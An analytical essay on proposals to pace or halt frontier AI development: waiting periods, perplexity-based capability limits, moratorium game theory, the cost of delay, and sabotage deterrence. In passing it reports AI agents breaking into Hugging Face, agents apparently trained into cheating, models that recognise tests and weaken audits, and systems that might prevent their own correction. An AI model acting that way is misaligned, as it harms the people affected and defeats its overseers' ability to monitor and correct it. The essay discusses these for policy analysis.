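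In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) compares the combined effect to a licence to train. The agency could act without the evidence of an imminent catastrophe that the FRONTIER Act would require. Parekh, who writes for investors, also notes that capability thresholds threaten Nvidia's sales less directly than a cap on computing would. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which is understandable given that his company had to withdraw two models in June because of an unpublished order.

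He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### What Anthropic does already

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though its staff may use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports his argument that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

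The company also put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It used the time to improve alignment and protect its model weights from theft, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities research to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Amodei denies that any incident prompted the training delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

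The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates how little the 14-day rule might achieve in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. He considers this generous because fewer than six generations may remain and because he assumes that research stops completely during each wait.

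In practice, researchers would keep working with the older model during the wait. If the new model would let them work twice as fast, then in a 90-day wait they would do work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so the wait would delay them by only 45 days. The table applies both assumptions to six generations.

| Wait after each model | Total delay if research stops during the wait | Total delay if research continues at half the speed |
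|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days |

In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months under the favourable assumption and 6 to 9 months under the more realistic one. Waits of 14 days would fall far short under either assumption. If the new model speeds up research only slightly, the waits would add even less time, but there would also be less reason to fear a runaway process.

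A regulator would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which research improves capabilities. For now, Anthropic decides both itself. Safety research can produce better training methods as a by-product, as work on reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and the company's safety researchers may use the new model during the wait.

### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

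A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Developers could raise the limits as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They want a limit even on AI that shares human aims, because something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

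The plan needs a way to measure capability. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had suggested using perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time, and before each token it gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester records the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

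Suppose a medical note begins "The patient has a" and continues "fever of 39 degrees". The invented probabilities below are for two models, with each word counted as one token.

| Next token | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| of | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 39 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| degrees | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| All four multiplied together | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2 |
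| Log-perplexity | 1.15 | 0.69 |

To get the perplexity, the tester divides 1 by the product and takes the fourth root, because there are four tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which would be 0 for a perfect predictor. Neither model can predict "39" with much confidence, because nothing in the note reveals the patient's temperature. Real text contains tokens like this, so even an excellent model will not reach 0 on it.

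Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) explains that these are log-perplexities, which OpenAI measured on its internal source code. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from about 37% to 45%. Over the same period, the models went from fluent conversation to expert hacking and new mathematical results, even though the change in scores looks small.

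Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but he does not know what they will be. He also expects models at that level to be better at recognising tests, and current auditing methods to work less well. He therefore wants developers to promise not to cross certain limits until they reach a specific milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He has not proposed a number for the first limit or a start date.

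Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because better training methods weaken compute thresholds. If a company finds a way to get the same predictions from a tenth of the computing, its compute total falls but its model's perplexity does not change. An evaluator at METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), prefers perplexity for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

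Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with logarithms that add up to 80. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their scores are 0.80 and 0.64. The second company would appear to have passed Pachocki's 0.68 with a model no better than the first's. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this. Companies would also need a shared text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI is unlikely to share its source code with rivals.

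Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised three broader objections on 4 December. He argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, whose gains it does not count. A company could, for example, lower its score by training on text that resembles the test, without making the model more capable in general. The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious for safety, because OpenAI suspects that such training taught its agents to cheat before the Hugging Face incident. Kaplan still published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so they agree that one number is not enough.

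Perplexity also does not measure how far AI exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next token better than humans. Those models were far less capable than people at almost everything else. Developers would need separate tests of a model's abilities to relate a score of 0.7 to human ability.

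| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own rule | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Use of a new model in building the next, and capabilities that outrun safety | Use of a new model in building the next | Capability, partly measured by perplexity |
| When work may continue | After 60 to 90 days, if the model also meets the safety thresholds | After 14 days | When developers reach an agreed safety milestone |
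| Who enforces it | A government agency | Anthropic | No enforcer named |

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals instead set conditions for going on to the next model and leave the date open, so superintelligence could arrive within a few years if developers met the conditions quickly.

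The 2040 plan would also require a much longer delay. The start of 2040 is 13 years away, which is as long as 53 consecutive waits of 90 days or about 340 of 14 days. There will not plausibly be that many model generations, so a waiting period between models could not produce such a delay on its own. Governments would have to slow the research itself or cap capabilities for years at a time. They would also need China to take part, because the delay would be many times longer than the American lead. In these respects the plan is closer to MIRI's halt than to the companies' proposals, though unlike the Sanders bill, it is still based on the expectation that superintelligence will eventually be built.

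### Critics who want the companies to stop

Like MIRI, Häggström compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver should stop the car. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He belongs to a camp that wants companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

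Mowshowitz criticises Amodei's "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competitors copy them to win staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better practices, and that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

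Some evidence supports the race to the top. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors a month after Anthropic let METR in, and Anthropic published its perplexity scores less than two weeks after OpenAI did. But disclosing a score or admitting six evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing for three months, and neither company has shown that rivals will copy one that large.

Amodei considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic's public position was more open to stopping in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the company asked the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated temporary pause or at least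 a slowdown.

### Who sets the pace, and who gains

David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, objects that companies should not set their own pace. Anthropic chose its 14 days, decides which models the rule covers, and can drop it. Amodei answers that a government agency should take over these decisions, and the employees also addressed their letter to the government. The objection is stronger against OpenAI's plan, which, as Parekh notes, gives governments no role. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI acted on that in September by pausing training of its most capable models, but it did not tell the public until the end of November.

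Others suspect that the companies would benefit too much. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Investors did not seem to fear the slowdown, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the day the essay came out. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company was also facing growing criticism from its former allies in AI safety.

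The objection that slowing development protects the leading companies applies more to a ceiling on capability than to a waiting period. A waiting period delays whichever company has just built the best model and gives the others time to catch up. With a ceiling, if three companies have reached it and a fourth is about to, none of the three can lose its place to a better model, and they can win customers while the ceiling stays in place. The agency that decides when to raise the ceiling would also rely on those companies for most of its information.

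The strongest practical objection is that China could catch up while American companies wait. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A single 90-day wait would use up at most half of a six-month lead, even if research stopped completely. Six waits would set American companies back nine months on the more realistic assumption in the table above, or 18 months if research stopped completely, so they could fall behind if they waited alone. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back, mainly tighter controls on chips, and so has room to take reasonable precautions. This is persuasive for the first few waits, but over several years it works only if the controls widen the gap faster than the waits close it, or if China slows down too.

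### How far governments have moved

In September 2026, while Trump was hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed it as progress on the international part of his plan. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But it does not limit what either country may build, and it depends on governments learning of incidents promptly. That is doubtful, since OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents in July.

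Trump rejected international control of AI in the United Nations debate that month. He can accept a hotline because, unlike an agreement on pace, it leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they can.

Britain is trying to involve more countries. On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's statement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

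The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. The announced subjects do not include a limit, but they would support pacing, because a government needs disclosure and independent checks to tell whether companies are keeping to a limit. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so Britain may spend 2027 asking other countries for commitments that its own law does not yet require.

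## The case for and against an international moratorium

Approval rules and waiting periods let companies continue towards superintelligence once they meet certain conditions. Supporters of an international moratorium think that nobody yet knows what those conditions should be, and that a mistake could be irreversible. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, and the former Labour minister Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, make much the same argument. Critics differ over which of its premises they reject.

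| Premise | Who denies it | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may be near | Scientists who think current methods will not lead to it | Today's models lack basic abilities that even animals have |
| Nobody can show in advance that it would be controllable | Developers who want to continue with safeguards | They expect to learn how to control it by studying each new generation of models |
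| The harm could not be undone | People who expect failures to grow gradually | Operators would notice the early ones and correct them |
| No country can stop alone | Advocates of unilateral pauses | A leading company that stopped might persuade others to follow |

Miotti writes that no technical solution for controlling superintelligence is in sight, but the case for a moratorium requires only the weaker premise that nobody can demonstrate control beforehand. That is hard to dispute for now, since METR thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment even in the company's July 2026 models. The premise about irreversible harm is less secure, because companies have recovered from every incident so far and people may get many more chances to correct mistakes. Supporters answer that correction will work only until a system can prevent it, and nobody knows when that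 will be.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, challenges the idea that pausing alone is pointless. In his plan, a leading company would halt frontier training and move its researchers to alignment and products. It would resume if other companies did not follow, so it would risk only part of its lead. For the same reason, such a pause could start a moratorium but not replace one.

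The argument also depends on the claim that a halt would do less harm than it prevented, though supporters often leave this unstated. Most of the disputes below are about that claim.

### Whether rivals would comply

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called an international treaty "fanciful" in 2024. He thought a country months behind might never catch up, so each side would be too tempted to break out of an agreement. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that had kept its promise would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

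The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes both men and replies that the answer depends on how bad, as well as how likely, each side thinks a disaster would be. The table applies the post's model to invented payoffs. A country gets 10 for winning the race and −10 for losing it, but if the winner loses control of its AI, both countries get −90. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

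| | Both expect a 2% risk of losing control | Both expect a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds alone | 8 for the builder, −11.6 for the other | −10 for the builder, −26 for the other |
| Both build | −1.8 each | −18 each |

At 2%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by building, whatever the other does. At 20%, a country that builds alone expects to lose 10, so neither wants to break an agreement. But a country that thinks its rival is building should build too, because it expects to lose 18 if it builds and 26 if it doesn't. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this kind.

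With these payoffs, the change comes at a risk of 10%. It would come at 1% if losing control were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and at Ash's 50% only if the two were equal. A reader commenting on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* objected that individual leaders might value winning very highly, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. That would raise the risk at which they were willing to stop.

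Inspections could help whether the believed risk is above or below 10%. At a believed risk of 5%, a secret builder expects to gain 5. If its rival finds out early enough to restart its own project, the two race and each expects to lose 4.5. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of early discovery is below about 53%. At a risk of 2%, inspectors would need about an 82% chance of catching a cheat in time to deter cheating. At 12%, neither country wants to cheat, but each should keep the agreement only while it thinks the chance that the other is already cheating is below about 19%. These figures support the argument in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) that a pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes more than it needs trust.

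Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They compare ordinary development with a faster and riskier kind. Suppose that being first is worth 100 more than being second, and that a country can raise its chance of being first from 50% to 80% by speeding up while its rival does not. Speeding up brings an expected gain of 30. If the added danger reduces each country's expected payoff by less than 30, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction is larger, mutual caution is stable.

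The model also covers a race that lasts for years, in which both countries earn money from ordinary AI. While AGI is far off, each country risks losing many years of that income by provoking the other, but as AGI gets close, being first matters more than the remaining income. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep early, before the danger was obvious, and hardest to keep when AGI is close.

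A large lead causes a different problem, because the leader may pause while its rival keeps racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing none. Under their formulas, mutual restraint between two equally matched enemies is stable if both consider catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. The thresholds differ when one country would win 88% of the time if both raced. The leader would pause, even if its rival kept going, once it considered catastrophe about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The country behind would not stop until the ratio reached about 3.6. Between those ratios, it would use the leader's pause to catch up. American opponents of a halt fear that China would do this.

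Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest. Two of them, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. The group's model makes pausing more attractive than a real halt would be, because a country that pauses in the model can still win the race later without any risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that countries care more about their lead over each other than about safety. Under that assumption, a country that pauses alone loses security immediately, while loss of control remains a problem for the future.

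A treaty therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe, which inspectors cannot check. A government that privately put the risk at 2% could sign and then cheat. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimates of 5% and 10% were at or just below the line in the example above, where a treaty would hold only with good inspections. The two countries also distrust each other's motives. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks that companies' competing incentives could make even a slowdown unlikely. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggests that a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties.

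### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would allow 62 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it allowed if it reduced the risk by about 0.8 percentage points (62/80).

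Other assumptions give very different answers. The third row below uses years of life instead of lives, with an assumed average of 40 years left per person.

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of one percentage point of extinction risk | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends all deaths | 62 million lives | 80 million lives | 0.78 points |
| It prevents half of them | 31 million lives | 80 million lives | 0.39 points |
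| It gives everyone 20 extra years | 1.24 billion years of life | 4.8 billion years of life | 0.26 points |
| It ends all deaths, but the delay adds a 0.1% chance of extinction from another cause | 70 million lives | 80 million lives | 0.88 points |
| It ends all deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 62 million lives | 1.08 billion lives | 0.06 points |

Even if new treatments took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would push the whole process back by a year and still result in about 62 million more deaths.

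The length of the halt matters much more. Under the assumptions in the first row, a ten-year halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 7.8 percentage points to be justified, and a twenty-year halt by 15.5. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could therefore not justify a ten-year halt, even if it removed the risk completely. A 10% risk would justify at most 13 years. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and are prepared to wait decades. They can defend this by arguing that the true risk is higher, or by counting future generations. In the last row, removing a 10% risk would be worth a delay of more than 170 years.

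The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to wide attention, has made the most detailed case against a long wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to the common example of Russian roulette, because everyone alive will otherwise die anyway. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

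In practice, people could also wait for safer methods. The next table shows the best delay according to Bostrom's formula. The risk starts at the level in the first column and falls each year by the given fraction of its current level.

| Risk at the start | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
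| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Waiting is usually a waste of time if the research makes almost no progress, and a short delay is enough if it progresses very fast.

One of his simplifications makes these delays too short. He assumes that people have forty years left, with the same risk of death in each, which implies that 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die every year. The real figure is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are young enough to face little risk for decades. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using actual death rates, which rise slowly as today's population ages, lengthens the best delay from eight months to about ten years. If the risk starts at 5% and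 falls at the same rate, the best delay under the formula is still zero.

Valuing the near future more than the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, though the effect can reverse if life with superintelligence would be much better. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving them priority shortens the best delay. In comments on a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. His results address arguments for a long halt based on the interests of people now alive, but not arguments based mainly on ensuring that humanity has a future.

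Bostrom does not oppose every pause. He recommends moving quickly to build a system capable of AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest just after such a system is built, because developers can then study the system itself. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. That would be a short international moratorium. OpenAI's president said in September that its latest model might count as AGI, so by Bostrom's reasoning the right time to pause may be close.

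### Whether a pause would store up a sudden jump

A ban on large training runs would not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods, and developers could use both when the ban ended. If each year the number of chips doubled and better methods cut the computing needed to a third, effective computing power would be 216 times greater (8 × 27) after a three-year halt. The first new model might be far more capable than any that people had learned to manage.

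Developers would have at least the same chips and methods after three years without a halt as after a three-year halt, and probably more. The danger of a halt is that, once it ended, developers would skip the intermediate models, whose failures might have served as warnings. The size of the jump would depend on what the agreement covers. Under MIRI's draft, governments would track chips and ban much of the research. If the stock of chips stayed the same and methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the jump after three years would be about 3.4-fold.

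Governments could also lift the ban in stages. If they raised the limit threefold every six months, developers would take about two and a half years to use a 216-fold increase, and evaluators could examine a model at each stage. This works only if the agreement does not collapse first. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 ended with more than 50 Soviet tests in about two months. If a country had secretly prepared to leave an AI agreement, its rivals would have a strong reason to use all their stored computing power at once. The objection is therefore strongest against a long halt that does not limit chip production and has no agreed process for ending.

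### Surveillance, concentrated power and war

Bostrom also warns that governments might build "a strong control apparatus" to enforce a pause and push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would create some authoritarian risk, but think the present course creates more. Enforcement would become more intrusive the longer it lasted. At first, inspectors would mainly have to watch large data centres, which is closer to inspecting factories than to watching citizens. Monitoring researchers' work and conversations is much more intrusive. As methods improved, smaller computers would become dangerous too, until governments had to choose between inspecting home computers and letting the ban fail.

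A halt could also concentrate power. MIRI's council would let two governments decide what the rest of the world may build. Bostrom expects that if a national pause exempted the armed forces, work would move into secret military programmes with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. He thinks a verified international ban might avoid this but would be more likely to become permanent, since no country would be left to continue the work. Officials might keep postponing the launch of superintelligence, each time for good reasons.

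Racing also concentrates power, because a country or company that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else. *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (Axios, 2026) describes a plan meant to avoid both outcomes. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", under which several companies in several countries would develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of one year. No single project would get far ahead, but governments would need inspections throughout.

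The greatest danger in enforcing a moratorium is the use of force, partly because most alarms would be false. Suppose intelligence agencies screen 1,000 data centres, two of which hide illegal training. A method that detects 90% of illegal sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others would raise about 52 alarms, of which 50 would be mistaken. A government that attacked on that evidence would nearly always hit a site with no illegal training. It would need to send inspectors first, but under MIRI's draft either great power could veto an inspection on its own territory.

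### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described an alternative called "mutual assured AI malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If a country seemed close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies and cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would try to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position, since data centres are easy to disrupt.

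The main attraction of threatening sabotage is that it would require no agreement between governments. They would not have to define superintelligence in law, sign a treaty or admit foreign inspectors. In the two-power game, the threat would reduce the gain from building alone, as inspections would.

However, the threat of sabotage has to work before the dangerous system exists. In nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates for a visible attack, whereas a country trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to detect progress inside a computer, decide that the rival was about to cross some line, and strike in time. Recursive self-improvement could take place in data centres that looked no different from outside. Developers could also spread the work over many sites or keep copies of the model elsewhere. A nervous government might attack too early, and its target might respond with more than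 a cyberattack. Fear of sabotage would also give both sides a reason to hide and fortify their projects.

Deterrence by sabotage and a treaty have some features in common. The final penalty in MIRI's draft treaty is also an attack on data centres, but the suspect would first have a chance to explain and inspectors would have a chance to inspect the site. Hendrycks and his co-authors likewise want governments to make their AI projects more transparent and agree on which forms of sabotage to expect. Without such steps, a country might mistake an ordinary data centre for part of a bid for world domination.

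In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an enemy's AI weapons, rather than race to develop AI or restrict it. They want the country to be able to avoid disaster however AI develops. These measures would also reduce the harm if someone cheated on a treaty, but they would give less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

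### Too early or too late

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He told the Financial Times in 2023 that the debate about existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He considers restrictions on AI research counterproductive, because nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work.

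Comparing AI with a cat is a poor way to judge how dangerous it is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need an animal's understanding of the physical world, and AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. LeCun could still be right that superintelligence requires new methods, but the AI systems now doing much of the leading companies' research could help find them. The need for new methods is therefore no longer a reason to expect superintelligence to take a long time.

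If superintelligence were far off, a law against it would do little harm. A British law passed in 1990 forbids scientists to grow human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Nobody came close to that limit until 2016, so for about 25 years it prevented almost no research. Hunt cites Britain's standards for in vitro fertilisation as an example of regulating a powerful technology before it fully developed. That example is weaker, because the first baby conceived in this way was born in 1978 and Parliament did not legislate until the 1990 law. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, unlike the embryo limit, would stop projects that companies are carrying out now. LeCun's objection therefore applies more to low limits on training than to a ban on superintelligence itself.

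Miotti responds to the objection that a ban is premature by arguing that governments may soon be unable to enforce one. He thinks that as methods improve and chips become more efficient, the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years. Small states and terrorist groups might then be able to build it. If he is right, governments that wait for proof of danger could be too late to stop development.

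The estimate of deaths caused by delay allows a rough comparison between halting too early and halting too late. A halt that began three years too soon would cause about 186 million deaths on the assumption least favourable to a halt, that superintelligence would otherwise have ended all deaths immediately. Waiting three years would be the worse mistake if it added more than 2.3 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Bostrom also warns that if people conclude an early pause was pointless, they may refuse another when they need it.

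Governments could reduce both risks by agreeing now on the events that would start a halt, and by registering chips and testing inspections in the meantime. These preparations would be worth making even if LeCun were right. But the approach depends on someone recognising the warning signs, and OpenAI missed several before the Hugging Face incident.

### What researchers could do with the time

An extra year is worth having only if people use it to reduce the risk, by about 0.8 percentage points on the calculation above. That is about a thirteenth of a 10% risk, but more than three-quarters of a 1% risk. The case for a long halt is therefore much stronger if the danger is large and researchers know how to reduce it.

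Amodei's opinion on a pause has changed. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause then to have achieved much. By January 2026 he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But he still called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he was asking for an extra year or two, since researchers could now study dangerous behaviour directly, though he still rejects a full stop.

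The same reasoning can support a halt, since MIRI's draft would let researchers keep studying existing models. But they would not get new, more capable models, and would eventually learn less from the old ones. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest for weeks or months after a dangerous system first exists, then slower for about a year before declining.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the abilities to make AI safer and to judge how dangerous it is. A halt provides only restraint, so someone would still have to pay for research on safety and risk. Many of the people best able to do that research work for companies that sell AI. If investors withdrew their money during a halt, safety teams could shrink along with the rest of the company. A treaty could prevent this by requiring companies or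 governments to fund the work. Irving's plan to move staff to alignment would have a similar effect within one company.

A delay can be useful for some purposes, such as the security repairs Anthropic made while it postponed training. Engineers can usually tell when they have fixed a security flaw, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would stay under control once it was more capable than its testers. Amodei's year or two could be enough if more capable models fail in much the same ways as those of 2026, but if they fail in new ways, researchers might spend even a much longer halt solving the wrong problems.
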